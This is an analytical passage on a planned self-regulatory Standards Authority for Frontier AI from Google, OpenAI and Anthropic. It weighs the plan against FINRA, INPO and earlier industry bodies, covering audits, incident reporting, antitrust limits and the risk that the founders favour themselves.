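In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a plan that grew out of his proposal, according to an AFP report published by Digital Journal in September. The three companies had begun talking before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

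The companies' proposed body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Their plan for federal oversight stalled along with a draft executive order, so they now hope to launch the authority on their own by early 2027. Stan reported on 28 September that members of their working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. By early December the companies had not announced a launch or an appointment.

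The plan has opponents inside and outside the industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among its critics.

The companies have not said how the Authority would punish a member, who could join, whether membership would be mandatory, or whether outsiders would sit on the board. These details distinguish FINRA from Responsible Care, so it is too early to treat the Authority as the AI industry's equivalent of FINRA.

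### Would it fix the earlier weaknesses?

On paper, the proposal would fix some of these weaknesses. If the companies agree on pre-release tests, they will have a standard that a model can fail, which the Forum has not managed to produce. With certified auditors, someone other than the developer would check the results. An incident-reporting rule could also be stricter than the Forum's voluntary channel, particularly if it copied INPO's deadlines.

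Incident reports would need some protection from lawsuits, because companies have been reluctant to give frank accounts of failures to the AI Incident Database. INPO asks its members to keep its documents out of litigation. That may be harder for AI companies, whose customers are already suing them.

Defenders can also point out that INPO began without a law or an executive order. Nuclear companies wanted it, paid for it and later gave it more power. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had waited for the Trump administration to agree on an order, they might have waited for years.

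But the NRC already had the power to shut down a nuclear plant when INPO started, and no US agency has a comparable general power over AI models. Congress is considering bills that would create such a power. If one passed, the Authority would have a regulator behind it, as INPO did, and companies might cooperate with the Authority to avoid harsher government action. Until then, a member that disliked an auditor's report could leave, as Baidu and Access Now left the Partnership on AI for other reasons.

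The lack of government oversight also creates a legal problem. If an authority kept a member's model off the market, rivals could be accused of agreeing to restrict output, and no agency like the SEC would protect the authority. Its founders may therefore leave out penalties. King and Lenox noted that competition law had limited the chemical industry's use of penalties in the same way.

### Would it protect its founders?

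The companies that write a test have an advantage in passing it, because they know what it measures and have probably built their own procedures around it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also mostly sell access to models that they run on their own computers. Even without bad intentions, they might write standards that suit this business and are nearly impossible to meet for a company that lets people download its models.

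Audits also cost small companies relatively more. A $10 million audit would add 0.2% to the cost of a $5 billion model, but 20% to the cost of a start-up's $50 million model. The Authority could reduce this problem by auditing only the most capable models, or by charging according to size, as INPO does by basing fees on how many plants a member has.

Zuckerberg's opposition is ambiguous evidence. Meta would have good reason to object to an unfair plan, since it would have to compete under standards that three of its rivals had written. It would also have good reason to object to a fair and strict plan, because it received the lowest grade of the Forum members in the 2026 *AI Safety Index* and so has more to lose from an honest test.

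Outsiders on the board would help address both worries. FINRA gives public members a majority, and the Partnership on AI gave non-profits half its seats within months. The Forum's four founding companies promised an advisory board but never appointed one, which is a poor precedent because three of them are planning the Authority.

Certifying auditors may matter most, because the White House has already told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. If officials, insurers or large customers insisted on auditors certified by the Authority, no developer could easily stay outside it, and a bad report would cost money. The Authority would then have much of the power that the Forum lacks, and its three founders would have a say in who inspects their competitors.
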